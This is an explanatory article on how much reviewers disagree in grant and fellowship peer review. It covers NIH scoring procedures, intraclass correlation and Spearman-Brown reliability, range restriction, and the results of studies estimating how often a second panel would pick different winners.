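# Reviewer disagreement in grant and fellowship selection, and the use of partial lotteries

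## How applications are judged and how agreement is measured

Most public money for research reaches scientists through grant peer review. A funder invites applications, asks experts in the field to score them, and funds the highest-rated until the budget runs out. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2025), in *Registered report protocol*, cite an estimate that more than 95% of academic medical research funding is awarded through peer review. They report that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spends around $50 billion a year on health research, about four fifths of it through competitive grants. Fellowship programmes, which pay for a person's time and training, choose their fellows in a similar way.

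Experts who score the same application often disagree. When a funder can pay for only one application in five or one in eight, a difference of a point or two between reviewers may decide who gets funded. Researchers have measured this disagreement for more than forty years, and some funders have changed their methods because of it. The Swiss National Science Foundation, New Zealand's Health Research Council and the British Academy have used partial lotteries, in which reviewers sort the applications and the funder chooses among some of them at random. Whether that is sensible depends largely on how informative the scores are.

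### From submission to decision

NIH publishes its procedure in some detail, and many other funders use a version of it. According to *First-Level Peer Review*, a guide from NIH's National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), a scientific review officer (the staff member who runs the panel) checks that each application is complete and assigns reviewers. Funders commonly check eligibility at this point too, such as whether the applicant is at the right career stage or the topic falls within the scheme.

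At least three panel members then read the application closely. Each writes a critique and enters a preliminary score before the panel meets. Other funders commonly use two to five reviews per application, though the four Norwegian funders whose records Hesselberg and colleagues collected used two to nine. NIH scores run from 1 (exceptional) through 5 (average) to 9 (poor). NIH's reviewer guide (2025) groups 1 to 3 as high, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 9 as low.

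Since January 2025, reviewers of most NIH research project grants have answered three questions: whether the project should be done, whether the applicants can do it well, and whether the expertise and resources are in place. They score the first two and judge only whether the third is sufficient. The "overall impact" score, which is the one that counts, is a separate judgement rather than an average of the others. NIAID's *Scoring & Summary Statements* gives the example of a project that is not innovative but that a field needs to move forward, which reviewers may still score as exceptional. Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each factor, so two reviewers can agree on every strength and weakness of an application and still give it different overall scores.

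Preliminary scores determine which applications the panel discusses. NIH panels usually discuss about half, those with the best average scores; the others receive written critiques but no overall score. In 2026, under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), most panels discuss only 30–35% because of record numbers of applications and a backlog from the previous autumn's lapse in federal funding. The middle third is not discussed but can still be funded, and the lowest third is ruled out as "not competitive".

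According to reviewer guidance from the Center for Scientific Review (CSR), which runs most NIH panels, the review officer also looks before the meeting for any reviewer whose scores are out of line with the rest and alerts the chair. If the difference persists, the chair makes sure the panel discusses it. After the discussion, every panel member, including those who wrote no critique, privately gives a whole-number score from 1 to 9. NIH averages the scores, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes 1.3 and then 13. For some grants, including the R01, its standard research grant, NIH also converts the result into a percentile that ranks the application against others, with lower percentiles being better.

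These final votes can't be used to measure how much experts agree independently, because the voters have all heard the same discussion and can see the assigned reviewers' scores. Studies of agreement therefore mostly use the preliminary scores. The meeting may change less than its role in the procedure suggests. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

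The funding line is the place in the ranked list where the money runs out. At NIH, an advisory council considers how applications fit the programmes of the institute that would fund them, and the institute's director then decides. About half of the institutes used to set a "payline", a score or percentile within which they would normally fund applications. NIH (2025) ended reliance on paylines from the January 2026 round, and staff now weigh the reviews together with health priorities, career stage and geographic spread. The cutoff was not sharp even before this change. DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous biomedical scientist who has served on NIH panels, reports in the post *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes* that in the 2025 fiscal year NIH funded nearly all applications only down to the 4th percentile, compared with roughly the 9th in earlier years. The overall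 success rate that year was about 13%, so many awards must have gone to applications ranked below the 4th percentile, where staff funded some and passed over others.

NIH has since proposed to go further. Its *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) proposes that panels keep scoring applications, but that applicants and funding staff see only a category: "most competitive" for the top quarter, "competitive" for the next quarter, and "not discussed". One reason NIH gives is that scores are estimates "with imperfect discriminative ability". In comments sent before the consultation closed in October, the Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that scores may not distinguish two applications ranked next to each other but may still reflect a real difference between one near the top and one near the bottom. The statistics below show how both claims can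 be true.

Fellowship selectors mainly judge what a person will do with the time, because the project matters less than it does for a project grant, or does not yet exist. They therefore rely on references, tests and interviews as well as a written application. Two markers can grade the same test independently, which makes their agreement easy to check, but the candidate might have done better on another day or on another test. Interviewers in the same room hear the same answers, so their agreement is weak evidence of what a second interview would have found. References are the hardest case because a referee often writes for only one candidate, and selectors then cannot tell whether a favourable reference reflects a strong candidate or a generous referee.

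### Reliability, validity and bias

Reliability is how far repeated, independent judgements of the same applications give the same result. If one qualified reviewer gives an application a 2 and another gives it a 6, and such gaps occur across many applications, the scores are unreliable. A narrower question is whether one reviewer would give the same application the same score twice. Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, examined both kinds of consistency among 605 experienced reviewers. Research on funding decisions mostly concerns agreement between reviewers.

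Validity is how far scores track what the funder wants to select for, such as the quality of later work. If a panel scored applicants only by their number of publications, its scores would be almost perfectly reliable, because reviewers would nearly always get the same count. But the scores would have little validity if applicants with more publications did not go on to do better research.

Bias is a systematic tendency to favour or disfavour some group of applicants. The University of Kentucky's *NIH simplified review framework*, a briefing for its own researchers, gives the example of reputational bias, in which reviewers are lenient with famous applicants and give unknown ones extra scrutiny. NIH names this risk as one reason for its new criteria, under which reviewers no longer give the investigator a numerical score. Bias can also make reviewers' scores agree more closely, for example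 when every reviewer favours the same famous laboratory.

Of the three, reliability is by far the easiest to study, because it requires only the scores. Testing validity requires an independent measure of how good each proposal was, and Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) note in *When zero may not be zero* that no accepted gold standard exists. Citation counts are the usual substitute, but critics object that they miss novelty and rigour. Reliability still matters to anyone who cares about validity. Hesselberg and colleagues compare the reviewers to a thermometer, whose readings are good enough to act on if they differ by 0.3°C but not if they differ by 3°C, whatever the reason for the gap. They also warn against wanting perfect agreement, which might only mean that the funder had picked reviewers who think alike.

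### The intraclass correlation

The usual measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It starts from a simple picture of where a score comes from. Erosheva and colleagues write each score as the sum of an overall average, an amount that belongs to the application (some are better than others) and an amount that belongs to the particular reading of it. The last part takes in everything else: the reviewer's taste, severity, attention and mood. The scores in a pile vary partly because the applications differ and partly because the readings do, and the ICC is the share of the variance that comes from the applications:

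ICC = between-application variance / (between-application variance + within-application variance)

An ICC of 1 means that all reviewers of an application give it the same score and that scores differ between applications. An ICC of 0 means that knowing which application a score belongs to does not help predict the score. Under this model, the ICC also equals the correlation between the scores that two independent reviewers give the same application.

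Here, differences in how severely reviewers score lower the ICC. Suppose one reviewer gives three applications 2, 4 and 6, and another gives them 4, 6 and 8. They rank the applications identically, but the ICC is only 0.6 because one reviewer is always two points harsher. Including severity is usually right for a funder, because different applications go to different reviewers, and an applicant assigned the harsher one loses two points by chance. More elaborate models can separate out severity if each reviewer has scored enough applications.

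The figure described so far is single-review reliability, the ICC of one reviewer's score. Funders average several scores, and averaging cancels part of the noise. With k independent reviewers the within-application variance of the average falls to one k-th of its former size, while the variance between applications stays as it was. If ρ stands for the single-review reliability, a little algebra then gives the Spearman–Brown formula for mean-score reliability, the ICC of the average:

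mean-score reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If a single review has a reliability of 0.25, which is within the range reported in studies of real funders, the formula gives (4 × 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 1 / 1.75, or 0.57, for four reviewers. For nine, it gives 2.25 / 3, or 0.75. Each additional reviewer improves reliability less than the one before. A second reviewer raises it from 0.25 to 0.40 and a third raises it to 0.50, but going from nine reviewers at 0.75 to a reliability of 0.90 would take eighteen more. The formula assumes that reviewers err independently. Reviewers who belong to the same school of thought, or who have talked to each other, share some of their errors, so adding another of them improves reliability less than the formula predicts.

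Many authors treat 0.75 as the mark of adequate reliability, but the number is a convention. Hesselberg and colleagues describe it as the usual definition of "acceptable or 'good'" reliability, and they calculate that funders with single-review reliabilities between 0.17 and 0.37 would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach it. Erosheva and colleagues quote a scheme from psychological assessment in which 0.75 is "excellent", 0.60 to 0.74 is "good", 0.40 to 0.59 is "fair" and anything lower is "poor", and they call these cut-offs rules of thumb. Four reviewers with a combined reliability of 0.57 are "fair" on that scheme. How low a reliability a funder can tolerate depends on the consequences of a wrong decision and the cost of adding reviewers.

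Reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, the standard statistical account of measurement error, the correlation between a score and any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability, as long as the errors in the score are unrelated to the outcome. A single review with a reliability of 0.25 could correlate with the quality of later work at 0.5 at most, and the average of four such reviews at about 0.76. Real correlations may be much lower.

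### Agreement in points

Hesselberg and colleagues used a different measure, average deviation, in their study of 134,991 Norwegian reviews. It is the average distance between each reviewer's score and the application's mean score. If three reviewers give 1, 2 and 3, the mean is 2, the distances are 1, 0 and 1, and the average deviation is 0.67 points. The researchers preferred this measure to the ICC partly because it is in the same units as the scoring scale, so anyone who knows the scale can interpret it.

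The two measures can give completely different results. In the invented scores below, three reviewers use NIH's scale to rate each of four applications in two competitions.

| Competition | Application | Scores | Mean | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | A | 1, 3, 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Mixed | B | 5, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Mixed | C | 6, 5, 7 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Mixed | D | 8, 9, 7 | 8 | 0.67 |
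| Similar | E | 2, 1, 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Similar | F | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Similar | G | 2, 4, 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Similar | H | 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 0.67 |

Reviewers disagree by the same amount in the mixed and similar competitions, with a variance of 1 within each application. Even if the applications were equally good, averages of three such scores would differ by chance, with a variance of about 0.33 (1 divided by 3). Subtracting this from the variance of the mean scores gives the variance due to real differences between applications. In the mixed competition, the four means have a variance of 6.67, which leaves 6.33 for real differences and gives an ICC of 6.33 / (6.33 + 1), or 0.86. In the similar competition, the means have a variance of 0.33, which leaves nothing for real differences and gives an ICC of zero.

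Both results are correct because they measure different things. Average deviation measures how far apart the reviewers' scores are, and two thirds of a point on a nine-point scale is close. The ICC measures how well the scores distinguish these particular applications, which is what a ranking needs. Three reviewers this close together could rank A to D with confidence but could not rank E to H at all. Because average deviation measures only closeness, it can also make a panel look better than it is. If every reviewer gives every application a 2 or a 3, the average deviation will be small whether or not anyone has read the applications.

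This is range restriction, the fall in measured reliability when only applications of similar quality are compared. NIH's doubts about its scores and the neuroscientists' defence of them are compatible, because the same scores can separate the strongest applications from the weakest but fail to separate those of similar quality near the funding line. Erosheva and colleagues warn that a zero ICC from a set of uniformly strong proposals does not show that reviewers score at random. They add that with only two or three reviewers per proposal, standard estimation methods can return exactly zero even when the proposals do differ.

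Some studies report Krippendorff's alpha instead, which is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed to the disagreement expected by chance.

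## How closely individual reviewers agree

In real competitions, the single-review reliability of grant scores is usually between about 0.15 and 0.40. Erosheva and colleagues collected figures from earlier studies of the US National Science Foundation (Cicchetti, 1991), the Australian Research Council (Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2001 and 2003) and the American Institute of Biological Sciences (Carpenter and colleagues, 2015), which reviews applications for other funders. They also analysed scores from that institute and from the US National Institutes of Health. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) examines applications to the Austrian Science Fund from 1999 to 2009. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the Norwegian study, whose protocol they had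 registered a year earlier.

| Funder | Source | Applications | Range covered | Single-review reliability | Mean-score reliability (average number of reviews) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Science Foundation | Cicchetti | 150 | All | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4) |
| Australian Research Council | Jayasinghe and colleagues | 2,331 | Top 78% | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) |
| Austrian Science Fund | Mutz and colleagues | 8,329 | All | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) |
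| AIBS | Carpenter and colleagues | 260 | All | 0.14–0.41 | 0.25–0.58 (2) |
| AIBS | Erosheva and colleagues | 72 | All | 0.37 | 0.64 (3) |
| NIH | Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 | All | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | Hesselberg and colleagues | 1,050 | All | 0.29 | 0.65 (4.7) |
| Kavli Trust (Norway) | Hesselberg and colleagues | 297 | All | 0.26 | 0.61 (4.5) |
| Research Council of Norway | Hesselberg and colleagues | 21,627 | All | 0.23 | 0.50 (3.5) |
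| Dam Foundation (Norway) | Hesselberg and colleagues | 1,716 | All | 0.18 | 0.50 (4.6) |

None of the mean scores reaches the conventional threshold of 0.75. The Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviews per application to reach it. The Australian figures are probably a little low because the council removed the weakest applications before it asked outside reviewers for scores, so the reviewers never had the chance to agree about them.

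The Norwegian results also include a real case in which reviewers' scores were close but reliability was low. On a seven-point scale, reviewers at the Dam Foundation differed from an application's mean score by 0.54 points on average, the smallest gap of the four funders. The gap at the Kavli Trust was 1.00, yet its single-review reliability was higher. Dam's reviewers gave most applications similar scores, with a standard deviation of 0.84 against Kavli's 1.64, so even small disagreements were enough to reorder the applications. Kavli used only twelve reviewers, and its figures may reflect those individuals more than the funder.

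### The mock NIH review

The best-known estimate in the field is lower than any in the table. For *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real R01 applications, all of which NIH had funded at the first attempt or after one revision. The reviewers gave 83 scores, a little over three per application. The estimated ICC was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Even at the top of that interval, the average of three reviews would have a reliability of only 0.33.

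The reviewers' written critiques agreed no more than their scores did. The reviewers also had no shared way of turning an application's strengths and weaknesses into a score, although they had the same instructions. Reviewers who noticed the same flaws could therefore still give different scores.

Pier and colleagues acknowledged that they could not say whether the result would hold for a full pool of applications. According to Erosheva and colleagues, Brezis and Birukou (2020) nevertheless cited the study to support the view that there is "complete arbitrariness in the peer review process".

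### Why the estimate can be zero

Erosheva and colleagues wrote their paper in response to this result, and their main objection is range restriction. All 25 applications had won funding, so they probably differed much less in quality than a full pool would. The ICC could then be close to zero even if the same reviewers could easily have distinguished those applications from the ones NIH rejected.

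The small number of reviews per application adds to the problem. When true differences are small and each mean is based on three scores, subtracting the variance due to reviewer disagreement from the variance of the mean scores can easily give a negative number, which standard methods report as zero. Erosheva and colleagues worked through a case modelled on the top 55 AIBS applications, with a true variance of 0.015 between applications and 0.386 within them. If the variance of the mean scores was one standard deviation below its expected value, the estimated variance between applications was zero, even though the applications differed.

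The same authors found clear agreement over the full range of applications. Their NIH data were a random sample of R01 applications from Black and white investigators, submitted between 2014 and 2016. A single review had a reliability of 0.34 for NIH (confidence interval 0.31 to 0.37) and 0.37 for AIBS (0.22 to 0.52). The AIBS interval is much wider because there were only 72 applications. Averaging three reviews raised reliability to 0.61 for NIH and 0.64 for AIBS, which both count as "good" on the scheme from psychological assessment.

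They then ranked the applications by mean score and recalculated the ICC for the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. In both data sets, the estimate was zero for any top slice smaller than about 70% of the pool. When they started from the bottom instead, it was zero only for slices smaller than about 45%. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity of grant*, a shorter version of the argument, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee recommend against estimating reliability from restricted samples. They say researchers who do so anyway should at least label the figure "local".

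This demonstration probably exaggerates how much range restriction affects a study like the mock review. Erosheva and colleagues selected the top applications using the same scores whose agreement they then measured. Selecting by mean score narrows the spread of the remaining means, however much the applications truly differ. If scores follow a bell curve, reviewers distinguish between applications equally well at every level of quality, and single-review reliability is about 0.35, this procedure would give a reliability estimate of zero for any top or bottom slice smaller than roughly 50–60% of the pool.

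Pier's reviewers, by contrast, scored applications that other people had selected. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, if one set of three reviewers picks the top 18% and a fresh set scores them, single-review reliability should fall from 0.34 to about 0.2. Range restriction would then explain a good part of the gap between the NIH figure and zero, but not all of it. The rest may be due to chance in a sample of 83 scores, or the mock reviewers may have agreed with one another less than NIH's own reviewers did.

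### An experiment with a wider range

The preprint *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) had far more reviews per application and a wider range of proposal quality. It used data from an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 R01 proposals. Each proposal had about 26 reviewers, so a shortage of reviews can't explain low agreement. NIH had funded half of the proposals at their first submission, with scores averaging 1.9. The other half were early versions that NIH had turned down, with scores averaging 3.9 where the panel had scored them.

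Even so, the researchers estimated that three reviewers' overall impact scores had a reliability of 0.2, and calculated that reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Both figures correspond to a single-review reliability of about 0.08, less than a quarter of what Erosheva and colleagues found in NIH's own scores.

Of the criteria they judged, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were just counting publications and past grants. Reviewers agreed much less about whether the research was significant. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 there would take 17 to 21 reviewers, depending on whether differences in how harshly reviewers score count as error.

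The researchers also counted how often critiques used certain types of words, such as praise or words about ability. Three critiques of the same proposal had almost nothing in common on this measure, while one reviewer's critiques of different proposals resembled each other. But word counts are a crude way to compare arguments, since reviewers can make the same point in different words.

Several things could explain why agreement was so much lower than in NIH's own data. The sample still lacked the weakest applications, on which reviewers might have agreed most easily, because NIH eventually funded a revised version of every proposal it had first rejected. The experimenters had also replaced the applicants' names with invented ones, which removed any agreement that came from a shared opinion of a well-known laboratory. The experiment can't show how much each of these mattered, but it makes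 it hard to attribute all the low results to samples made up only of funded work.

### The Marie Curie fellowships

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) found much closer agreement between reviewers. The Marie Curie Actions are EU grants for research training and mobility, and most of the applications in the study were for individual fellowships. Three experts independently scored each of 24,897 proposals on four or five criteria, which the funder combined into a total from 0 to 100. The average deviation among the three experts' totals had a median of only 5.4 points, and was 8.3 points or less for three quarters of proposals. The ICC was 0.67. When the same experts later met to agree on a score, it differed from their original average by ten points or more in only 1.5% of cases.

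The Marie Curie scheme's ICC of 0.67 is much higher than the single-review figures in the table, almost certainly because it describes the average of three scores. When two experts scored the same proposal on the same criterion, their scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.37. If the criteria counted equally, the published correlations would imply a correlation of about 0.39 between two experts' totals, which corresponds to 0.66 for the average of three experts under the Spearman–Brown formula. Single-review reliability in the scheme was therefore about 0.4, which is at the top of the usual range but not far above the 0.34 and 0.37 that Erosheva and colleagues found for NIH and AIBS.

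The gap in points is small largely because the scores bunch together. The final scores averaged 79.8, with a standard deviation of 11.0, so experts made little use of the bottom half of the scale. If three experts picked numbers at random from the whole scale, their average deviation would be about 19 points. If they picked at random from a bell curve with the spread that the Marie Curie scores imply, it would be about 9 points. The actual figure was 5.4. Most of the apparent closeness therefore comes from the experts' shared habit of scoring around 80, and the rest comes from shared judgement of the particular proposal.

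The Marie Curie experts agreed somewhat better than most reviewers, and the bunching of their scores does not explain their intraclass correlation (ICC), because giving every proposal a similar score tends to lower it. Reviewers for the Austrian Science Fund also bunched their scores on a 100-point scale, with a mean of 81.8, but Mutz and colleagues found a single-review reliability of only 0.26.

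In about 14% of cases, either one expert's score was far from the other two or all three scores were at least ten points apart. This happened about twice as often in economics, the social sciences and the humanities as in physics or chemistry. The separate criteria also added less information than one might expect from the form. An expert's scores on different criteria correlated at 0.56 to 0.74, much more strongly than two experts' scores on the same criterion. Pina and colleagues concluded that experts first formed an overall opinion and then scored each criterion to fit it.

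### Whether reviewers agree with themselves

Some of the disagreement between two reviewers arises because the same person can score the same application differently on different occasions. Schmaling and Gallo found no earlier study that had measured this inconsistency in grant review, so they asked some of the 605 reviewers in their 2024 simulation to score the same material again after two weeks.

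The reviewers read short summaries of proposals' strengths and weaknesses, not full applications, and scored each summary from 1 to 9. The summaries were like those that assigned reviewers give to the rest of an NIH panel. All the reviewers scored the same summary of an outstanding proposal with no weaknesses. Each also scored a second summary, which described a risky approach, a risky investigator or both.

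The average overall scores followed a sensible order, from 1.95 for the flawless proposal to 2.78 for the risky investigator, 3.49 for the risky approach and 4.03 for both risks. But individual scores varied widely, especially for the weaker proposals. About 55% of reviewers gave the flawless proposal a 2, while only 29% gave the proposal with both risks a 5, its most common score. All the reviewers of a given summary were shown the same strengths and weaknesses, so their scores differed because they attached different numbers to the same flaws, as Pier and colleagues had found, and not because some reviewers missed a flaw.

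Eighty-three reviewers completed the second round. The form now listed only words such as "outstanding", without the numbers, to make it harder for reviewers to remember their earlier answers. The ICC between a reviewer's first and second overall scores was 0.61 for the flawless proposal, 0.53 for the risky investigator and 0.62 for both risks. It was zero for the risky approach, but only 26 people rescored that summary, so the result may be due to chance.

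These figures are not comparable with those in the table. Everyone in each group scored the same summary, so the ICC measures whether lenient reviewers stayed lenient, not whether reviewers could tell proposals apart. For the flawless proposal, an ICC of 0.61 means that about 39% of the variance in scores came from reviewers being inconsistent with themselves, a typical error of around 0.6 points on the nine-point scale. The error could well be larger with a full application, which gives reviewers much more to notice or forget.

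### Weak, good and very good

The two studies that measured how many points apart reviewers were at different levels of quality both found that they differed more over weaker proposals. Marie Curie experts were further apart on proposals with low scores, and Schmaling and Gallo's reviewers were further apart on proposals with risks. Scores for excellent proposals have little room to differ because they are already close to the end of the scale, so these findings don't show that reviewers are best at judging the top of the range. A funder also needs to know whether the scores put the better proposal first, which closeness in points doesn't measure.

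By that test, reviewers detect large differences in quality more reliably than small ones. If one of Schmaling and Gallo's reviewers scored the flawless proposal and another scored the proposal with two risks, the flawless proposal would get the better score about nine times in ten. It would get the better score about seven times in ten against the proposal whose only weakness was the investigator. These estimates are based on the averages and spreads of the scores and ignore ties.

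In the slices that Erosheva and colleagues took from the NIH and AIBS rankings, agreement reappeared sooner when the slice widened from the weakest applications up than from the strongest down. If reviewers discriminated equally well across the whole range, it should have reappeared at about the same point from either end. This is further evidence that reviewers can tell weak applications from strong ones fairly well, but good ones from very good ones much less well.

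This may not matter much for a funder that supports half of its applicants, but for one that supports an eighth, nearly all the difficult choices are between good and very good applications. Erosheva and colleagues point out that reviewers might make these choices better if funders gave them a different task. NIH tells its reviewers to score each application against the full range of possible applications, so they may put most of their effort into identifying the weak ones. A separate group that saw only a shortlist and compared the applications on it directly might find differences that the present scores miss. Erosheva and colleagues propose that funders test this, since data from existing reviews can't settle it.

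## How often a second panel would choose different winners

Reliability describes scores rather than funding decisions, so a funder with a mean-score reliability of 0.5 may still want to know how many of its grantees would have won again if different experts had read the same applications. Statisticians can estimate this from the reliability, or compare decisions in the few cases where two sets of reviewers have judged the same proposals.

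### From reliability to wrong decisions

Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing Quality of Selection Procedures*, calculated how many selections are wrong at a given level of reliability. They used the same model of scores as the ICC and assumed that applications' true quality and scoring errors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). They also assumed that errors are equally large for strong and weak applications.

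Suppose a funder can pay for 20 of 100 applications. Twenty of the hundred are truly the best, and the funder picks the twenty with the highest average scores. Because the two groups are the same size, every weaker application that gets in keeps out one of the best. A single formula therefore describes how well the selection worked:

share of winners who are among the best = P(Q > c and S > c) / p

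Here p is the proportion funded. Q is an application's true quality and S is its average score, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A proportion p of the bell curve lies above the cutoff c. The correlation between Q and S is √R, where R is the mean-score reliability. Under these assumptions, the share of wrong selections depends only on the reliability and the proportion funded.

The same formula gives how many winners a second panel would also pick, if the second panel's average score replaces Q. Each panel's scores correlate with true quality at √R. If the panels have nothing else in common, their scores correlate with each other at √R × √R, which is R.

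If reliability is 0.5, a panel's scores have a correlation of 0.71 with true quality and 0.5 with the other panel's scores. The table shows the results for a funder that supports 10% or 30% of applicants. The last row uses NIH's figures: a single-review reliability of 0.34, an average of 2.79 reviews per application and a success rate of 18%.

| Case | Mean-score reliability | Funded | Truly best applications that the panel picks | Winners that a second panel would also pick | Winners that a random draw would also pick |
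|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 0.50 | 10% | 47% | 32% | 10% |
| Example | 0.50 | 30% | 64% | 52% | 30% |
| NIH | 0.59 | 18% | 60% | 47% | 18% |

If the funder in the first row had 100 applicants and could fund 10, it would pick about five of the ten best, and a second panel would repeat about three of its ten choices. If it could fund 30, it would pick about 19 of the 30 best, and a second panel would repeat about 16 of its choices. A second panel would repeat a smaller share of the choices when there are fewer grants because more of the winners needed an error in their favor as well as a good application, and the second panel would make different errors.

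Researchers disagree about how many of the same proposals a second panel would choose. In a survey reported in *Can’t We Do Better?*, respondents imagined two panels of ten experts, each choosing 20 of the same 100 proposals. More than half thought the panels would share 10 choices or fewer. In an earlier survey by Herbert and colleagues, the most common answer was 15. With a reliability of 0.5, the model predicts about 9 shared choices.

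Bartoš and Martinková applied their method to most of the funders in the table of reliabilities above. The share of winners who were not among the best was lowest, at 18%, at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funded about half of its applicants. It was highest, at 75%, under the lowest reliability estimate for the American Institute of Biological Sciences, where only 5% won and two reviewers scored each application. Much of the difference came from the proportion funded. When they compared the funders at equal success rates, the largest gap fell from 58 percentage points to 30.

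These error rates make selection look worse than it is, because most mistakes involve applications close to the funding line. Under the same assumptions, the average quality of the winners is √R of the way from the average of the whole pool to the average of the truly best applications. At a reliability (R) of 0.5, the funder gets 71% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give, even though at a 10% success rate more than half of its winners are not among the truly best.

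The estimates are also optimistic in assuming that scores are valid and that reviewers' only fault is inconsistency. If reviewers consistently reward the wrong things, more of the best applications lose, so Bartoš and Martinková describe their error rates as lower bounds. Shared prejudice would not lower the repeat rate, however, because two panels with the same prejudice will make much the same choices.

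The normality assumption matters most when a funder supports only a few applicants. If a few proposals were far better than the rest, with no gradual tapering as on a bell curve, two panels would probably both choose them, and the model would understate how often winners repeat. But reviewers also seem to be worse at telling good applications from very good ones than weak from strong, which would make the model overstate it. The figures are also averages over many competitions. In a single round with ten grants, the two panels could easily share one winner or six.

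### Two sets of reviewers for the same proposals

Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon published the best-known repeat of grant review in *Science* in 1981. According to Harnad's *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (1985), they took 25 funded and 25 declined NSF proposals in each of three fields: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. They then obtained new reviews by post from about four reviewers per proposal, as NSF had done. In each field they ranked the 50 proposals twice, once by the NSF reviewers' average scores and once by the new reviewers' average scores. They counted a "reversal" whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other.

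A second set of reviewers would have reversed the funding decision on about 25% of proposals, compared with 50% if both rankings had been random. Cole and his colleagues concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on the proposal and its author, and about half on the luck of which reviewers it gets.

Harnad thought that this exaggerated the results. NSF's programme officers read the reviewers' comments as well as their scores, and in economics they also consulted a panel, which the experiment did not repeat. A proposal that moved from one half of the ranking to the other might therefore have kept its grant. He also argued that the reversals gave no information beyond the correlations between the two sets of average scores, which were 0.60 to 0.66. This is consistent with the bell-curve model, in which those correlations imply 27–30% reversals, close to what Cole and his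 colleagues counted. But applicants can understand a reversal rate more easily than a correlation.

Harnad also objected that the sample was half funded and half declined, whereas the three programmes had funded only 36–41% of new proposals in 1975. Under the model, a lower funding rate increases the share of winners that a second set of reviewers would replace. With a correlation of 0.63, that share is about 28% when half of the proposals are funded and about 35% when 38% are.

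Hodgson (1997) compared how two similar Canadian review systems judged the same proposals. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) summarises the results for the 248 proposals using kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.29 for the ranking of proposals and 0.44 for whether a proposal was clearly fundable. The 25% reversal rate at NSF corresponds to a kappa of 0.5, so the American and Canadian results are fairly similar.

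Many later studies report the percentage of applications on which two panels made the same decision. Bieri, Roser and colleagues (2021), in *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications*, cite four studies, including those by Cole and Hodgson, in which independent panels agreed on 65–83% of applications. These percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the success rate. Two panels that each funded 10% of applicants by drawing lots would agree on 82% of them, because both would reject most of the pool, whereas at a success rate of 50% they would agree on half.

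The share of winners that both panels chose is more informative. In a study of Australian early-career fellowships, two panels both funded 23% of applicants and both rejected 60%. If the panels had similar success rates, each funded about 31–32% of applicants and chose about 73% of the other's winners. That is well above the 52% in the example with 30% funded. Reviewers may be able to compare early-career researchers more consistently than projects, but one small comparison is weak evidence for that.

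Bieri and colleagues compared the Swiss National Science Foundation's normal procedure for postdoctoral fellowships with one that used only reviewers' scores. Of 134 applications, 80.6% had the same outcome under both methods, and 59 of the 72 winners were the same. However, the study is a limited test of how often a second panel would choose different winners, because two of the three reviewers in the simplified procedure had also scored the application for the normal one. Much of the luck in which reviewers an application got was therefore common to both decisions.

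Agreement between the two methods depended on where an application ranked. The normal procedure first sorted applications into those to fund, those to reject and those to discuss. The two methods agreed on about 97% of the applications sorted into the fund and reject groups, but on only 64% of the 67 discussed. Because the panels funded about half of the discussed applications, random decisions would have agreed with theirs on 50%. Replacing the discussion with one more reviewer's score therefore changed more than a third of the outcomes near the funding line.

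*Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a comparison in Australia in which two simplified panels agreed with the official process on 72–74% of decisions. The simplified panels scored proposals differently, so some of the disagreement may come from the change of method and would not occur if a second panel repeated the official process.

### Resampling a single panel

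Funders rarely pay for two panels, but researchers can use the first panel's scores to approximate a second. Graves and colleagues did this for 2,705 proposals submitted to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009. The council had 45 panels, each with 7 to 13 members, and funded 620 proposals, or 23%.

For each proposal, the researchers repeatedly drew scores at random from those its panel members had given. They put each score back before drawing the next, so one member's score might count twice and another's not at all. This technique, called bootstrapping, creates slightly different versions of the same panel. The researchers then checked whether the proposal stayed on the same side of the funding line.

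255 proposals, or 9%, won funding in every version, while 61% never did. The remaining 29% won in some versions and lost in others. Of the 620 proposals that the council actually funded, 59% lost in at least one version.

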